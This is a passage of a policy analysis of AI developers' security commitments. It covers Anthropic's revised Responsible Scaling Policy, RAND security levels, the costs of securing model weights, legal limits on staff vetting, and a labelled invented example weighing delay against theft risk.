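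Anthropic's account closely fits the adoption condition. The next security level cost much more than the last, the threat of a mandate had weakened, and Anthropic kept the protections it had already built and paid for. But this is one company explaining its own retreat. RAND judged only SL5 impossible at the time, which does not explain why Anthropic gave up a promise at SL4. Gekker and colleagues thought a developer could reach SL4 in two to three years.

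The old promise was also weaker than many people believed. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency," such as a clearly bad actor racing toward catastrophe. From October 2024, the company could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent measures. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic's commitments had always been conditional, although the company did not correct people who read the pause as binding. They came to see the rewrite more favorably because they preferred honesty about constraints to a promise the company would not keep.

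The rewrite still shifted the burden of proof. Under the old policy, Anthropic was held to the higher standard by default and could lower it only if it acknowledged the overall level of risk and pressed the US government to regulate. The lower standard is now the default, and Anthropic doesn't have to do anything to keep it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8, lists three:

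- If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay its own models if necessary.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but not necessarily delay anything.

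Anthropic's commitments to delay apply when it is far ahead or when all its rivals are careful, but not in a close race against at least one careless rival, when a developer has the most reason to cut corners. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

"Highly capable" is also a demanding test. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI is dramatically accelerating AI progress. Anthropic clarified in its July revision that maintaining the existing pace does not count as acceleration, even if progress would have fallen by half without AI tools. It reasons that such a trend might simply continue, but a model responsible for half of AI progress would still be a valuable target for theft.

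Anthropic has replaced the old promise with published security goals, and it grades its own progress toward them. One goal was to launch ambitious research projects on protection against the best-resourced attackers, and Anthropic (2026) announced on April 2 that it had done so. The research could make SL4 or SL5 cheaper for everyone, but launching it does not in itself make any model more secure.

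A year earlier, Google DeepMind had described its strictest measures as recommendations for the industry, and OpenAI added its clause on competitors in April 2025. Anthropic's change therefore moved it toward terms its rivals had already chosen. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering more transparency in return.

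### What higher security costs

Developers have published little about the cost of security. Anthropic expected ASL-3 to require 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks, and in May 2025 it reported 5.2 percent. A developer with 4,000 employees that put 10 percent of them on security at $500,000 each would spend $200 million a year, about 0.3 percent of the annualized revenue that Reuters reported for Anthropic last summer. Salaries alone are unlikely to stop a leading developer from keeping its security pledges.

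The burden on research is harder to estimate. Anthropic reported that its new rules on code changes did not significantly slow its engineers, partly because Claude helps with routine reviews. Approvals for access to weights take more time. If 300 researchers each made two requests a day and waited 15 minutes for each, the company would lose 150 working hours a day, or about 19 full-time employees. A company could bear that loss, and good tools could shorten the wait. Working on a network with no outside connection, as SL5 requires for models not yet in production, is much more disruptive because staff must move code, data and results across a guarded boundary. No developer appears to have published a measurement of how much SL4 or SL5 would slow its research.

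Money alone would probably not buy SL5, because a company cannot design defenses against methods that only intelligence agencies have seen.

Long construction times also undermine promises to strengthen security once a model crosses a threshold. Gekker and colleagues estimate that SL4 takes years to build, but a developer may learn only weeks before a release that its model has crossed the threshold. A company that waits until then must hold back its best model for years or break its promise. It can avoid that choice only by building early, when it has the least commercial reason to do so.

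Technology could reduce the burden. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing, which protects weights inside secure hardware while a model runs, as the fourth most important area of AI security. They ranked a tamper-resistant module for storing weights eighth.

Most of the evidence on the companies' current security comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic reports that its ASL-3 controls remain in place. xAI claims protection against thieves without state backing, which would put it near SL3. OpenAI, Google and Meta do not appear to have announced a RAND level for their whole operation, and no outside body appears to have published one for any of the five companies. Roughly once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance with its policy, but the review covers procedures and does not assess whether the defenses work.

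### Measures that may need a law

A company acting alone may be unable to put some protections in place, however much it is willing to spend. Staff vetting is the clearest example, and a few features of American employment law support this point.

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from making applicants or employees take lie detector tests, but it allows the federal government to test the staff of certain national security contractors. Under immigration law, an employer generally may not turn away US citizens, refugees, people granted asylum or many permanent residents because of their citizenship status, unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. Workers on temporary visas lack this protection, but the ban on discrimination by national origin covers them too. The Justice Department sued SpaceX in 2023, alleging that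 the company had wrongly cited export rules as a reason not to hire refugees and people granted asylum. The department dropped the case in 2025, but a developer that voluntarily limited sensitive jobs to citizens would risk a similar suit.

A private company also cannot search intelligence files on its applicants, an obstacle that chemical plants face with the terrorist watchlist.

The argument from employment law does not apply to most other measures against insiders. With an employee's consent, and within limits that vary by state, a company can check criminal records, past jobs and finances. It can also require two people to approve access, monitor its own computers and keep staff out of projects they do not work on. Anthropic did several of these things without being legally required to. Employment law alone therefore cannot justify its decision to exclude sophisticated insiders from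 ASL-3.

Even where the law does stand in the way, Congress could solve the problem without a general mandate. Defense contractors lawfully limit classified jobs to citizens because federal rules require it. Congress could authorize the same citizenship checks for developers that join a voluntary program, along with rules on privacy and appeals.

An AI developer that adopted strict vetting on its own could lose some of its best researchers, many of whom are not US citizens. Those who resent questions about debts and foreign relatives can move to a rival that does not ask them. Defense firms have less of this problem because every company that does classified work asks the same questions. Nobody seems to have measured how many researchers would leave. Travel restrictions and on-site living quarters would presumably drive away more.

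### Where commercial and national interests part

Defenders of voluntary security can reply that developers have strong reasons of their own to protect their weights. A company that spent years and hundreds of millions of dollars building a model does not want a competitor to get it for free. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its security after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model that OpenAI suspected was copied from its own through distillation. OpenAI restricted which employees could discuss sensitive projects, kept some technology on computers with no outside connection and blocked internet connections unless staff had explicitly approved them. No regulator ordered these measures, some of which resemble RAND's higher security levels.

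This reply is strong when the thief would compete for the same customers. It is weaker when a spy service quietly uses a stolen model for hacking or weapons research, because the developer may never lose a sale. The commercial value of a set of weights also falls when the developer releases something better, but a state can keep using the old model to attack hospitals.

Private and public interests differ most clearly over delay. Suppose a developer is three months ahead of its nearest American rival and eight months ahead of its nearest foreign one. SL4 would delay it by two months but cut the chance that the foreign state steals the model from 50 percent to 10 percent. A theft would erase the whole eight-month lead.

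| Invented case | Without SL4 | With SL4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead over the American rival | 3 months | 1 month |
| Lead over the foreign rival if no theft occurs | 8 months | 6 months |
| Chance of theft | 50% | 10% |
| Expected lead over the foreign rival | 4 months | 5.4 months |

The country gains 1.4 months on its foreign rival, while the developer loses two thirds of its lead over its American rival. With these figures, SL4 is in the national interest whenever the chance of theft without it is above about a third. The developer may still refuse to adopt it, because its American rival is not trying to steal the model and will catch up.

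The example also weakens Anthropic's argument against acting alone. The company fears that careless developers will set the pace if careful ones slow down, but a fast developer with poor security may also help a state that steals from it advance faster. If the likely thief is a foreign government, a developer that moves quickly without protection keeps less of a lead than it seems to.

A rule that delayed every American developer by two months would leave the leader three months ahead of its domestic rivals and keep the country's gain. Belfield suggests enforcing such rules by letting companies accumulate large numbers of advanced AI chips only if they accept government oversight. This would cover developers that have no interest in Pentagon contracts. A developer that refused could not train a frontier model, so the arrangement would be closer to a license than to a partnership.
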